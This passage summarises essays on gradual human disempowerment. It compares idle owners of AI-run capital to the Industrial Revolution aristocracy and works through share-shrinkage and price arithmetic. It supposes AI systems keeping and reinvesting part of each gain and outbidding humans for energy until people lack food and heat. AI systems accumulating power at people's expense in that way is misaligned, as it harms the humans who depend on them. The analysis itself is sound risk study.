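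Idle owners can lose economic power even if nobody changes the rules. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people who live off AI to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats began with most of the capital and political power, but much of the new wealth came from factories and railways that other people built. The essay argues that today's owners would also struggle to invest in every new industry, because new firms may not need their money and the AIs running those firms would understand them far better than human shareholders could.

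The AIs would keep part of each gain and reinvest it. If the original owners' share of the economy shrank by 1 percent each round, they would have 37 percent of their original share after 100 rounds. If it halved each round, they would have about 0.1 percent of their original share after ten. This is compatible with the fact that the British aristocracy kept nearly a third of England's land, because land became a much smaller part of the country's wealth.

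People whose share of the economy shrinks may still become richer. If the economy grew a thousandfold while their share fell to a hundredth of its former size, they would be ten times richer. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* itself expects that living standards may rise a great deal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that some people would continue to receive significant income from capital after wages disappeared, though it expects only a small fraction of people to own that capital.

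What owners can buy also depends on AIs' demand for the same goods. If owners' income grew tenfold but AIs bid up the price of energy twentyfold, owners could afford only half as much energy as before. They could end up short of food and heat even though nobody had broken a law or taken their property.
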